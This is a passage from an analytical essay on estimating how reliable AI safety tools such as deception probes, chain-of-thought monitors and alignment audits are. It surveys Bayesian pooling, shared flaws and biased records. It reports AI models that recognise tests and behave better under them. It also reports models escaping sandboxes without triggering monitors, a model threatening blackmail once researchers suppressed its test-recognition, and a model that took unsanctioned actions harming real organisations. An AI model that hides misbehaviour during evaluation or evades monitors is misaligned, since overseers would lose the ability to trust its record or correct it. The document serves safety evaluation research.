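In a fourth setting, explicit influence changed the model's behaviour about 99% of the time, which left only 15 cases where the right verdict was "no". Even if a monitor cleared all 15, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20% by the rule of three.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on the model behind it. When Boxo and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to spot deceptive arguments, GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the smaller GPT-4o mini. An assessor who pools "chain-of-thought monitors" or "language-model judges" as one method is combining tools whose accuracy may differ this much even in the same setting.

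### Why two rates need a two-variable model

Developers care about the trade-off between catching lies and raising false alarms, but balanced accuracy doesn't show it. Suppose two probes separate honest from deceptive responses equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.92, but use different thresholds. The strict probe catches 50% of lies and flags 2.3% of honest responses. The lenient one catches 97.7% and flags 50%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.74. In a million conversations with 1,000 lies, the strict probe would catch 500 lies and raise about 23,000 false alarms, while the lenient one would catch 977 and raise about 500,000.

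Fitting separate random-effects models to the detection rates and the false-alarm rates ignores the link between the two rates. Under such models, a new probe that catches 97.7% of lies with 2.3% false alarms would be as plausible as either of the two probes above, although no threshold could achieve those rates with the same separation. The models would also allow for a probe that catches half of all lies and flags half of all honest responses, which is no better than chance.

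Medical researchers face the same problem when they pool studies of a diagnostic test, because clinics use different cut-offs. Their standard solution is a *bivariate* random-effects model, which treats the two rates as a pair. For instance *i*, with detection rate Dᵢ and false-alarm rate Fᵢ, it assumes

(log-odds of Dᵢ, log-odds of Fᵢ) ~ Normal₂(centres μ_D and μ_F, variances τ_D² and τ_F², correlation r)

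The numbers of lies and honest responses flagged are then binomial with probabilities Dᵢ and Fᵢ, respectively. If instances differ mainly in their thresholds, *r* is strongly positive, because a lower threshold raises both rates. If they differ mainly in how well they separate lies from honest responses, *r* is negative, because better instances flag more lies and fewer honest responses.

This changes what we can infer from one failure. A probe that misses most lies may just need a lower threshold if it almost never raises a false alarm. If it also flags many honest responses, it has a worse problem and is stronger evidence against the recipe. A model of overall reliability can't distinguish these cases.

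The bivariate model has five parameters instead of two. With three or four instances, the data barely constrain *r*, so its prior matters even more than the prior on τ did. The model also needs both rates for every instance, but AuditBench reports only detection rates, and a paper that reports only AUROC provides neither rate.

### What existing hierarchical models pool

AI evaluators already use several models with the right structure for pooling reliability, but mostly to estimate how well an AI system performs. Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per group, and its units could be probes or monitors with little change to the mathematics.

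*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* estimates the chance that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. Its model, HIP-LLM, pools related areas, such as coding in Python and in C++, but treats broad domains, such as law and coding, as independent. It weights each area by how often users are expected to need it. It uses a set of priors rather than a single one and reports the range of resulting estimates. This approach would suit a safety method with only two or three tested instances.

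Two recent papers on AI agents separate luck from real differences, much as the beta-binomial model does. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) does this for an agent's average success rate over a set of tasks. Hardy and colleagues study how reliably a leaderboard ranks agents. On individual benchmarks, the ranking's reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks covered so few scaffolds.

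*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses a random-effects model to pool the links between behaviour and success across 126 configurations of software engineering agents. It warns that an I² of 80%, meaning that 80% of the observed variation reflects real differences, could occur when all the effects point the same way but differ in size, or when some point in opposite directions. This distinction matters for probes because a probe with an AUROC of 0.147 has the direction wrong.

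Research on automated grading comes closer to modelling how trustworthy a tool is. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes Bayesian models that estimate the biases of language-model graders while also answering the question the graders were used to study. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools studies of language models that mark short written answers, and lets each model's reliability vary by question. Simpler versions of its statistical model could give overly optimistic conclusions. For several questions, differences between studies and training methods were larger than differences between language models.

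No published study appears to have fitted a method-level model of reliability to deception probes, alignment audits or chain-of-thought monitors. So nobody has estimated from a full set of verdicts how much one probe's failure should lower the estimated reliability of the next. The mathematics is standard, and the main obstacle is a lack of data. For each probe, audit or monitor, researchers would need to publish four counts at the threshold they actually use: the number of deceptive cases, the number of honest cases, and how many of each it flagged.

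## Is the failure one bad draw, a weak subgroup or a flaw in every instance?

Even a full set of counts can't show why an instance failed. In the ten-instance record, nine instances each got 95 of 100 cases right and the tenth got 55. The tenth could be a rare failure of an otherwise sound method. It could belong to a weaker group, such as probes on large models. Or it could be the only one tested in conditions hard enough to reveal a flaw that all ten have. The scores fit all three explanations, but the next instance's chance of failing can be a few per cent under one and more than half under another.

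### A rare dud

The standard random-effects model fits a single bell curve to all the instances, so one failure widens the range for every instance and pulls the centre part of the way down. *Heavy-tailed* distributions, like the Cauchy distribution in the baseball example, allow for an occasional extreme instance without making the others more varied. The simplest is Student's t distribution. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random effects normality assumption* (Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) describes another, due to Beath, which mixes two bell curves with the same centre, a narrow one for ordinary instances and a wide one for outliers.

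The table compares likelihood-based fits of the normal model and Beath's mixture to the ten scores, treating the estimates as exact.

| | One bell curve | Two curves, one centre |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the failing instance | 12% | 0.4% |
| Centre | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the next instance is below 0.80 | 9% | 3% |
| Chance that the next instance is below 0.50 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Under the mixture model, the failure has almost no effect on the estimate for a typical instance. Compared with the normal model, a mediocre instance is less likely, but one worse than a coin flip is about seven times as likely. A safety case depends on how often such outliers occur, so calling the failure an outlier doesn't justify leaving it out.

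Panagiotopoulou and colleagues found 24 alternatives to the normal distribution in 27 articles. They simulated 22 kinds of record 1,000 times each, with 14 or 26 studies per record, and compared 15 statistical models. The choice of model made little difference to the error in the estimated mean. When studies varied a lot, every model's estimate of the mean was substantially biased, and the t distribution and Beath's mixture tended to do worse than the rest. In one simulated record, the average treatment effect was very probably positive, but a new study had a 45% chance of a negative effect.

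These results are discouraging if the hope is that a more sophisticated distribution will settle the question, but they don't test heavy tails on the problem they are meant to solve. The true distributions in the simulation were normal, skewed or split 30/70 between two groups, and none was designed to produce a lone outlier among similar studies. Ten instances are also too few to determine the distribution's shape. A heavy-tailed model makes sense here as a second calculation alongside the normal one, to see how much the answer depends on the assumed shape.

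### A weak subgroup

A mixture can also have two centres, one for good instances and one for bad. It then describes a method that works for some kinds of model or deception and not for others. The assessor may know what separates the groups, in which case a regression does the job:

log-odds of reliability = α + βx + u

Here x is a *covariate*, a known feature of the instance such as model size or the distance between the test data and the probe's training data. The coefficient β measures how much reliability changes with that feature, and u is the variation that remains. The assessor now only needs to judge that instances with the same x are exchangeable.

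Suppose each instance is labelled pass or fail, and that the nine sound instances faced data similar to their training data while the failing one faced quite different data. With a uniform prior and no covariate, every new instance has an estimated 2/12, or 17%, chance of failing. With separate uniform priors for the two groups, the estimate is 1/11, or 9%, for similar data and 2/3, or 67%, for different data. The failure now raises the estimate only for instances that face different data. But the 67% rests on one instance and a default prior, and partial pooling between the groups would bring the two estimates closer.

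A mixture model that finds groups without identifying what defines them doesn't give this protection. The assessor can't tell which group a new instance belongs to until testers have run it, so the 17% applies to every new instance.

Finding the right covariate is difficult because a lone failing instance always differs from the others in many respects, such as layer, model, date and author, and each of them fits the scores equally well. In Kumar's first stress tests, larger models seemed to have worse probes, but the difference disappeared in the later experiment with more varied training data. Model size had been a proxy for either the narrow training data or the choice of layer. An assessor who had lowered their trust only in probes on large models would have trusted narrowly trained probes on small models too much. The safest covariates are those that someone proposed before the failure.

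For monitors, a plausible covariate is the capability of the model being watched. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models try to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. AISI left out the 64% of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 declined to try. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. AISI's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes several properties that monitors depend on as weakening. A monitor's good record on last year's models therefore comes from a different subgroup than the model it has to watch now.

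### A flaw in every instance

For the third reading, add a switch at the level of the method. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the method has a flaw which makes every instance fail in realistic conditions. If there is no such flaw, each instance fails on its own with probability 5%. Testers then see one instance fail in realistic conditions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the flaw becomes

0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.05/0.0975 ≈ 0.51

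The odds that the flaw is present start at 1 to 19. A failure is 20 times as likely with the flaw as without it, so one failure raises them to 20 to 19. The chance that the next instance fails in realistic conditions rises from 9.75% to 54%.

That jump depends on the two assumed numbers. The table gives the probability of the flaw after one realistic failure.

| Prior probability of the flaw | Ordinary failures: 1% | 5% | 20% |
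|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 21% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% | 56% |

After one failure, a shared flaw is about as likely as not if its prior probability roughly equals the ordinary failure rate. So the more reliable a method's instances are thought to be, the more strongly one failure suggests a shared flaw. If a fifth of a method's instances fail anyway, the ordinary failure rate is enough to explain another failure.

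Now suppose that nine instances passed before the tenth failed. If testers ran those nine in realistic conditions, the passes rule out the flaw, which would have made all nine fail. The tenth is then an ordinary failure, and the next instance has a 5% chance of failing. A milder flaw that made only half of all instances fail would be almost ruled out too, with a probability of about 0.2% after nine realistic passes and one failure.

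If the nine tests could not have exposed the flaw, the passes were equally likely with or without it, so the probability stays at 51%. The record is the same nine passes and one failure whether or not those tests could have exposed the flaw.

Usually nobody is sure how realistic the tests were. The next table gives the probability of the flaw after the nine passes and the realistic failure, for two kinds of doubt, assuming that an unrealistic test can't distinguish a flawed method from a sound one.

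| Chance that an earlier test was realistic | Each test judged separately | All nine realistic or none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 51% |
| 10% | 29% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 34% |
| 90% | almost 0 | 10% |

The middle column applies if different teams built the nine tests in different ways, so that at least one was probably realistic. The last column applies if all nine used the same set-up. Nine passes are then no stronger evidence against the flaw than one pass, because a single mistake in the set-up would make all nine worthless. An assessor who is 90% sure the tests were realistic should still give the flaw a 10% chance.

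Testing a second instance in the conditions where the first failed is more informative than running many tests in the old conditions. If the second instance passes, that rules out the all-or-nothing flaw. If it fails, the odds of that flaw rise to 400 to 19, a probability of about 95%. Choosing a second instance with a different model family and training data also helps to rule out a weak subgroup, since two similar instances could fail for a reason that other instances don't share.

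### Models that recognise tests

The most serious candidate for a shared flaw in AI safety evaluations is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did so in the blackmail test described earlier. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, every evaluation it can recognise has the same flaw, however carefully the designers chose the scenario.

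The newest models commonly recognise that they are being tested. In a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of AISI's episodes, according to 凤凰网科技. In its own audits, Anthropic read the model's activations and counted only the transcripts in which Claude internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The shares were 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which quotes Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.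 Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

These percentages don't measure the probability of a shared flaw. For evaluations to fail together, a model must, in most of them, recognise that it is being tested and behave better because of it. A model that considers whether it is being tested in 96% of episodes may still act the same way in all of them. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often recognition occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction.

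Experiments on that second step have had conflicting results. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in a scenario where earlier models sometimes had. When they turned off the internal patterns linked to ideas such as "fake" and "fictional" and ran the scenario again, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail, according to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*. The conclusion that Claude had behaved well because it recognised the scenario as fake assumes that turning off those patterns changed nothing else that affects whether it threatens blackmail.

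peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried the reverse. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in 7%. The same line moved the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

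By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. All these results could be right for the models tested, because stated awareness can differ from internal awareness, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded very differently to the same sentence. The dispute has practical consequences. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated an incident in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

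Evaluation awareness also varies in ways that a covariate could capture, so it may be a weak-subgroup problem for some models and a shared flaw for others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families and found that awareness depends on family, size and type of training. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models mostly pick up on the structure of a prompt, while those near 12 billion parameters reason more about the situation and recognise more benchmarks from memory. Rewording prompts might therefore fix an evaluation for small models but not for larger ones. However, the information needed to recognise a test seems to be widespread. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined, a linear probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts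 with an AUROC above 0.7.

Developers already treat evaluation awareness as a problem that affects the whole method. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more prevalent than the company believes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator judged that no score from those tests would mean much.

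### Wrong verdicts and undercut verdicts

When a probe labels a known lie as honest, the testers learn that one verdict was wrong. Evidence that a model can recognise the tests may not reveal any wrong verdicts, but it weakens the reason for trusting all the verdicts that seem correct. Philosophers call this second kind of evidence an *undercutting defeater*. For example, if you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, you lose your reason for believing that the wall is red, although you have no evidence that it is another colour.

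A wrong instance adds one failure to the beta distribution's counts, while undercutting evidence removes successes. After 20 successes under a uniform prior, one failure raises the estimated share that fail from 4.5% to 8.7%. Discarding ten of the 20 successes as uninformative instead raises it to 8.3%, nearly the same. Discarding all 20 returns it to its starting value of 50%, a much larger change than the single failure causes.

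Kumar's probes show how this can happen without a bad score. In the main dataset, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. On Gemma 3 4B, the probe scored 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had answered correctly. Kumar infers that the probe detects the model's state under a deceptive instruction, which could be an intention to deceive or just the presence of the instruction. If the probe detects only the instruction, the scores are no evidence that it would detect lies told without one.

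Undercutting also limits what a large number of evaluations can achieve together. Suppose an evaluation catches 90% of models that would misbehave in real use and wrongly flags 5% of those that wouldn't. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave, a clean result lowers that to 2.6%. Now suppose the developer also thinks there is a 50% chance that a misbehaving model would recognise any such test and look exactly like a good model.

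| Result | Chance of misbehaviour, no recognition | With even odds of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| One clean result | 2.6% | 12% |
| Ten clean results | almost 0 | 11% |
| One flag | 82% | 70% |

Because the same doubt applies to every result, the second to tenth clean results together lower the risk by only one percentage point. To lower it further, a developer has to reduce the doubt itself, for example by testing whether the model behaves differently when researchers suppress its recognition that it is being tested.

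The possibility that a model hides its misbehaviour during tests does little to weaken a flag as evidence, because a model that was hiding it wouldn't trigger one. This matters when a model misbehaves in what it takes to be a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. The model had often reasoned that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that its justifications for this belief were invalid, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning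 mentions a simulation.

After incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. It attributes the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Using several methods helps only if they don't share the flaw. Help Net Security lists monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research as Anthropic's other sources of evidence about Claude. Some of these don't depend on fooling the model with a test scenario. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks models may understand how the company monitors them better than researchers believe. That understanding could weaken both evaluations and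 monitors, in which case the switch would belong one level higher, above both methods.

### Instances that share a family or a team

Instances often have something in common even if they don't all share a flaw. Probes on models from the same family read activations produced by similar training. Probes from the same team may share a dataset and coding mistakes. If one probe fails, the others in its group are more suspect than probes outside it.

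The remedy is another level in the model. The method has a distribution of families, each family has a distribution of instances, and each instance has its test cases. Write the reliability of instance *j* in family *i* as

θᵢⱼ = m + fᵢ + dᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is the family's departure from the method-level mean and dᵢⱼ is the instance's departure from its family. Let r be the share of the between-instance variance that comes from families. This is also the correlation between the reliabilities of two instances in the same family.

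Suppose there are *k* instances, with *g* in each family, and enough test cases that luck hardly matters. If V is the total between-instance variance, family differences contribute rV/(k/g) to the variance of the average, because there are only k/g families. Individual differences contribute (1 − r)V/k. The sum is V[1 + (g − 1)r]/k. For estimating the method-level mean, the *k* instances are therefore worth

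k/(1 + (g − 1)r)

independent ones. This has the same form as the formula for effective test cases, one level up. If all the instances come from one family, *g* equals *k* and the number can never exceed 1/r.

| Twenty instances | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 20 families | 20 | 20 |
| Two in each of 10 families | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Five in each of 4 families | 11.1 | 6.7 |
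| All in one family | 4.2 | 1.9 |

For Kumar's 32 scores, eight from each of four models, r was about 0.7, so the formula gives 32/(1 + 7 × 0.7), or 5.4. Even that overstates the evidence for a claim about probes in general, because all four models belong to the Gemma 3 family. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* covers 37 models from seven families. If the families were equally large and r were 0.5, its models would provide about as much evidence as 12 independent ones.

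Correlation also determines which other estimates fall after a failure. Suppose the method's mean reliability is known to be 0.95 and a thoroughly tested probe has a reliability of 0.55. If r is 0.5, the best linear estimate for an untested probe in the same family falls by half of the 0.40 shortfall, to 0.75. The estimate for a probe in another family stays at 0.95. In practice the mean is also uncertain, so the estimate for the other family would drop too, but by less.

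r is hard to estimate. With three families, an assessor has only three draws from the distribution of families, however many instances each contains, so the prior dominates the estimate, as it did with τ. Families also overlap with teams and datasets. A probe can belong to the Gemma family, one research group and one training recipe at once, and a statistical model with a separate term for each needs test results from many combinations. If one team built all the Gemma probes and another built all the Llama probes, no analysis can separate the effect of the team from the effect of the language model.

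### Does a good enough hierarchical model cover all this?

A statistician might reply that hierarchical models can handle all of this, since an analyst can add heavy tails, mixtures, covariates, switches and family levels. Even the shared flaw fits the exchangeable model of the earlier sections, using a prior that puts 5% probability on no instances working and the remaining probability on 95% of them working.

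The reply is mathematically correct. An ordinary beta distribution can match the switch at first. With a 9.75% average share of failures and ρ = 0.49, it gives the same 54% chance of a second failure after the first. The match is worse after nine realistic passes and one failure, when the beta distribution gives 10% and the switch gives 5%. But an assessor who estimated ρ from nine identical scores would have got zero, not 0.49.

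A bigger model can't supply data about the flaw. A record of 100 probes contains 100 draws from the distribution of instances but only one draw of the switch, because the method either has the flaw or doesn't. To learn how often methods have shared flaws, an assessor would need a record covering many methods. If three methods had shown no shared flaw, the rule of succession would give the fourth a 20% chance of having one, which mostly reflects the uniform prior. The 5% in the worked example has to come from an argument about how the method works, such as evidence that models can recognise tests.

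The hierarchical model also needs a record of which tests could have exposed the flaw, because the scores don't contain that information. Somebody has to think to record it for each test. Testers who had never heard of evaluation awareness would have had no reason to note whether an AI model recognised the scenario as a test, and a thousand more results of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the omission.

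Very flexible models also have this problem. A *Dirichlet process* prior lets the number of groups grow with the data, so an analyst doesn't have to specify it beforehand. In simulations by Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, these models gave the most trustworthy intervals for the mean in four of the six scenarios with two groups, when the fitting worked. But on a record drawn from a single bell curve, the model suggested at least four to eight clusters. Across all the models they compared, 44 of the 330 combinations of model and scenario were unusable because they failed to converge too often. Those records had 14 or 26 studies, more than most AI safety methods have. A flexible model can find only groups that differ in their scores, so it can't detect a flaw that left every score high.

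An assessor can still leave room for a flaw that nobody has thought of by giving some probability to the hypothesis that every instance fails in real use and none of our tests could show it. Passes won't reduce that probability, so if the assessor sets it at 2%, the next instance's chance of failing in real use can't fall below 2%, however many instances pass.

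## Does the record show all the failures, and who decides what counts as one?

The published record of an AI safety method leaves out an unknown number of failures, and researchers score some of the method's verdicts against labels that may be wrong. Either problem can change the estimated failure rate more than one new failure does, and an assessor can't detect either from the counts alone.

### Failures that stay unpublished

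Suppose the record of a probing method contains nine instances that passed and one that failed, which suggests a failure rate of 10%. If developers publish every pass but only one failure in five, the published failure represents about five, so they probably tested about 14 instances, of which 5 failed. The estimated failure rate rises to 5/14, or 36%.

If a failure is *w* times as likely as a pass to be published, the recorded odds of failure are *w* times the true odds, whatever the absolute chances of publication. Here *w* is 1/5, so recorded odds of 1 to 9 imply true odds of 5 to 9.

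Multiplying doesn't help when the record contains no failures, because five times zero is zero. The assessor needs a prior. With a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate after 20 passes and no failures rises from 4.5% to about 14% if *w* is 1/5. One published failure nearly doubles that, to about 26%.

Researchers hold failures back because papers reporting them get rejected, take time to write and earn few citations, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). *Rigor in AI* (2025) adds that the missing results can make other researchers too optimistic about progress. Neither paper measures *w* for safety tools. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) comes closest, with a pilot check of ten alignment papers. One of the ten met its standard for complete reporting, and none met its standard for independent verification. But a single researcher did the coding, and with only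 ten papers, the true share with complete reporting could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

### Failures found on purpose

Stress testers, by contrast, look for failures, which makes the recorded failure rate too high. Suppose they choose instances that already show signs of trouble, making a bad instance five times as likely as a good one to enter the record. If the record shows one failure in ten instances, that failure should count as only a fifth of a failure, and the implied failure rate is 0.2/9.2, or about 2%.

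| Chance that a failure enters the record, relative to a pass | Failure rate implied by nine passes and one failure |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 36% |
| Half | 18% |
| Equal | 10% |
| Twice | 5% |
| Five times | 2% |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that research on attacks against language models has both biases. Successful attacks make attractive papers, while failed attacks and failed replications may never be published. It concludes that neither academic attack papers nor developers' safety reports provide an unbiased census. Merging the two sources would cancel out their biases only by chance.

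Testers can also search for failures within one instance's range of uses. If a probe fails in 5% of settings, someone who tries 20 unrelated settings has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. Natarajan and colleagues published all ten of their scores for Gemma 2 9B, but a developer who heard only the lowest would lower their trust too far.

This discount is right for estimating how often a tool fails in ordinary use. It would be a mistake if the deployed model, or someone misusing it, could also search for settings where the monitor fails, because the stress testers' success rate would then be closer to the failure rate the developer needs to estimate.

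### What a register would fix

Even a complete list of failures isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, rules out using its entries to calculate attack-success rates or rank vendors, because public disclosures don't include how often the agents were exposed to each risk.

Testers would have to list every instance they planned to test in a register for probes or monitors before they knew the results. In the example above, the register would show 14 instances, four of them without a published result. The assessor would then know, without assuming anything about *w*, that the failure rate among those 14 was between 1/14 (7%) and 5/14 (36%). If each entry also recorded why the testers chose that instance, the assessor could analyse routine tests separately from deliberate searches. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording the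 exact model version and settings too, because a developer's update can make an old result obsolete.

### When examiners skip the hard questions

Answers can also go missing within a single test. American courts rely on "black-box studies" of forensic examiners, in which researchers hand out pairs of fingerprints or bullets whose origin they know and count the examiners' errors. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) found that in most of the studies that could be checked, about a third of the examiners who enrolled answered no items. Those who did answer left 27.5% of their items blank in a study of palm prints and about 36% in a study of bullets, and the published error rates did not account for the missing answers.

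Ignoring skipped items is harmless if examiners skip them at random, but there is some evidence that they don't. In the palm-print study, examiners working outside the United States were only 18% of the participants but made half of the false identifications. They were also 29% of the examiners who skipped more than half their items, compared with 19% of everyone in that analysis. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other traits linked to errors did not.

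Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, estimated how much missing answers could change error rates. In the palm-print study, 226 examiners each received 22 pairs of prints from different people, or 4,972 items in all. They answered 2,560 and made 12 false identifications. The error rate is 0.2% if every missing answer would have been right and 49% if every one would have been wrong.

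Their models use the same beta distribution as before, this time for the examiners' error rates. The *naive* model drops the missing answers. The *ignorable* model gives each examiner one probability of answering, drawn from a beta distribution, whether the answer would be right or wrong. The *non-ignorable* model gives each examiner two, one for items they would get right and one for items they would get wrong. Each model has two versions because examiners could also answer "inconclusive". The table shows the estimated false-positive rates with 95% intervals.

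| Model | "Inconclusive" counts as correct | "Inconclusive" counts as missing |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.6% (0.2–1.5%) | 0.8% (0.2–1.9%) |
| Ignorable | 0.5% (0.2–0.9%) | 0.6% (0.2–1.1%) |
| Non-ignorable | 8.4% (7.2–9.7%) | 28.4% (26.3–30.5%) |

An error rate of 8.4% means about 418 errors, of which the study recorded 12. The fitted model gives this rate because its examiners answer, on average, about 60% of the items they would get right and only 1% of those they would get wrong.

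That is hard to believe, and Khan and Carriquiry don't ask anyone to take it literally. Because the data were too weak to determine the model's parameters, they fixed the parameters at their most likely values, so the narrow intervals leave out most of the uncertainty. They expect more information about the examiners and items to lower the high estimates. In a simulated bullet study in their earlier paper, the observed error rate was 0.7% when the true rate was 3.6%. But data released later from the real study did not fit the simulation, since every examiner who had made a false identification had answered all their items.

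The 8.4% helps test how much the conclusion depends on why answers are missing. Khan and Carriquiry want courts to see the ignorable and non-ignorable results side by side, and an assessor of AI monitors could report both too. A probe gives a score for every case, but a monitor built on a language model may refuse some. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) left monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 out of one comparison because they blocked too many requests. If a monitor refuses mainly the most dangerous transcripts, its score on the rest is weak evidence of how reliable it is on the cases that matter most.

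### Is "unsure" a failure?

The scoring of inconclusive answers can affect an error rate more than the examiners' outright errors do. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated false-positive rates from two studies. For fingerprints, the rate is 0.1% if inconclusive answers count as correct and 21% if they count as errors. For bullets, the corresponding rates are 0.8% and 58% among examiners who were willing to rule out a match.

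They propose a compromise based on who gives the inconclusive answers. Imagine eight examiners and four items, with a quarter of all answers inconclusive. If two examiners are always inconclusive and the other six never are, the problem lies with those two. If all eight are inconclusive about the same item, it lies with the item. In real data, the share to blame on examiners is

variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

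The same calculation would work for several monitors that read the same transcripts and can answer "unsure". If they are all unsure about the same few transcripts, the testers chose ambiguous cases. In *'Inconclusives'*, a reply to Luby and Kadane, Biedermann (2026) describes an examiner's share of inconclusive answers as a measure of assertiveness. A monitor's assertiveness depends largely on the threshold chosen for it.

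### When the answer key is wrong

In the cases so far, researchers knew the right answers, but they often don't for deception. Models seldom deceive spontaneously when researchers need an example, so researchers instruct, pressure or train them to do it, and then label the results. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

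A model that says something false may be playing a part. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the role of a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President, and it wrote its lie as a scene that described its own posture. A benchmark would label that reply dishonest, although the model may have taken the task as fiction. In another test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then said it had done so deliberately, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user.

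A prompt can also change what a model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses test sets in which a reply counts as a lie if it differs from the model's answer under neutral conditions. That rule assumes the model holds the same belief in both conditions. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found that Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief, so its claim to be Qwen might be an honest mistake.

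A model trained to deceive may only learn a reflex, such as giving wrong answers to anyone called Alice, so its training doesn't prove that its wrong answers are deceptive. Labels based on a model's written reasoning miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. Cases from real use are often even harder to label, because they have more possible explanations.

The effect on a track record can be severe. Suppose testers collect 50 replies from a model told to be honest and 50 from the same model told to lie. In 20 of the second 50 (40%, within the range Kumar found), the model gives the true answer anyway, but the testers label all 50 as deceptive. One probe detects actual lies perfectly, and another detects only the instruction to lie.

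| Probe | Verdicts that match the labels | Verdicts that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| Detects lies | 80% | 100% |
| Detects the instruction | 100% | 80% |

Scoring against the labels ranks the two probes in the wrong order, because the worse probe gets a perfect score and the perfect probe gets a mediocre one. More test cases of the same kind would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong ranking.

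Random labelling mistakes do less damage, because they can't favour one probe's errors. If a share ε of labels is wrong at random, an instance with reliability θ will agree with the labels at a rate of

θ(1 − ε) + (1 − θ)ε

If reliability θ is 0.95 and a fraction ε = 0.1 of the labels are wrong, the score is 0.86. An assessor who knows ε can recover θ from the score. But if label quality differs between tests, that difference can be mistaken for a difference between instances. For example, suppose ten probes all have reliability 0.95, but five are tested with clean labels and five with labels that are 10% wrong. Even with unlimited test cases, the scores would imply a ρ of about 0.024, although the true value is zero.

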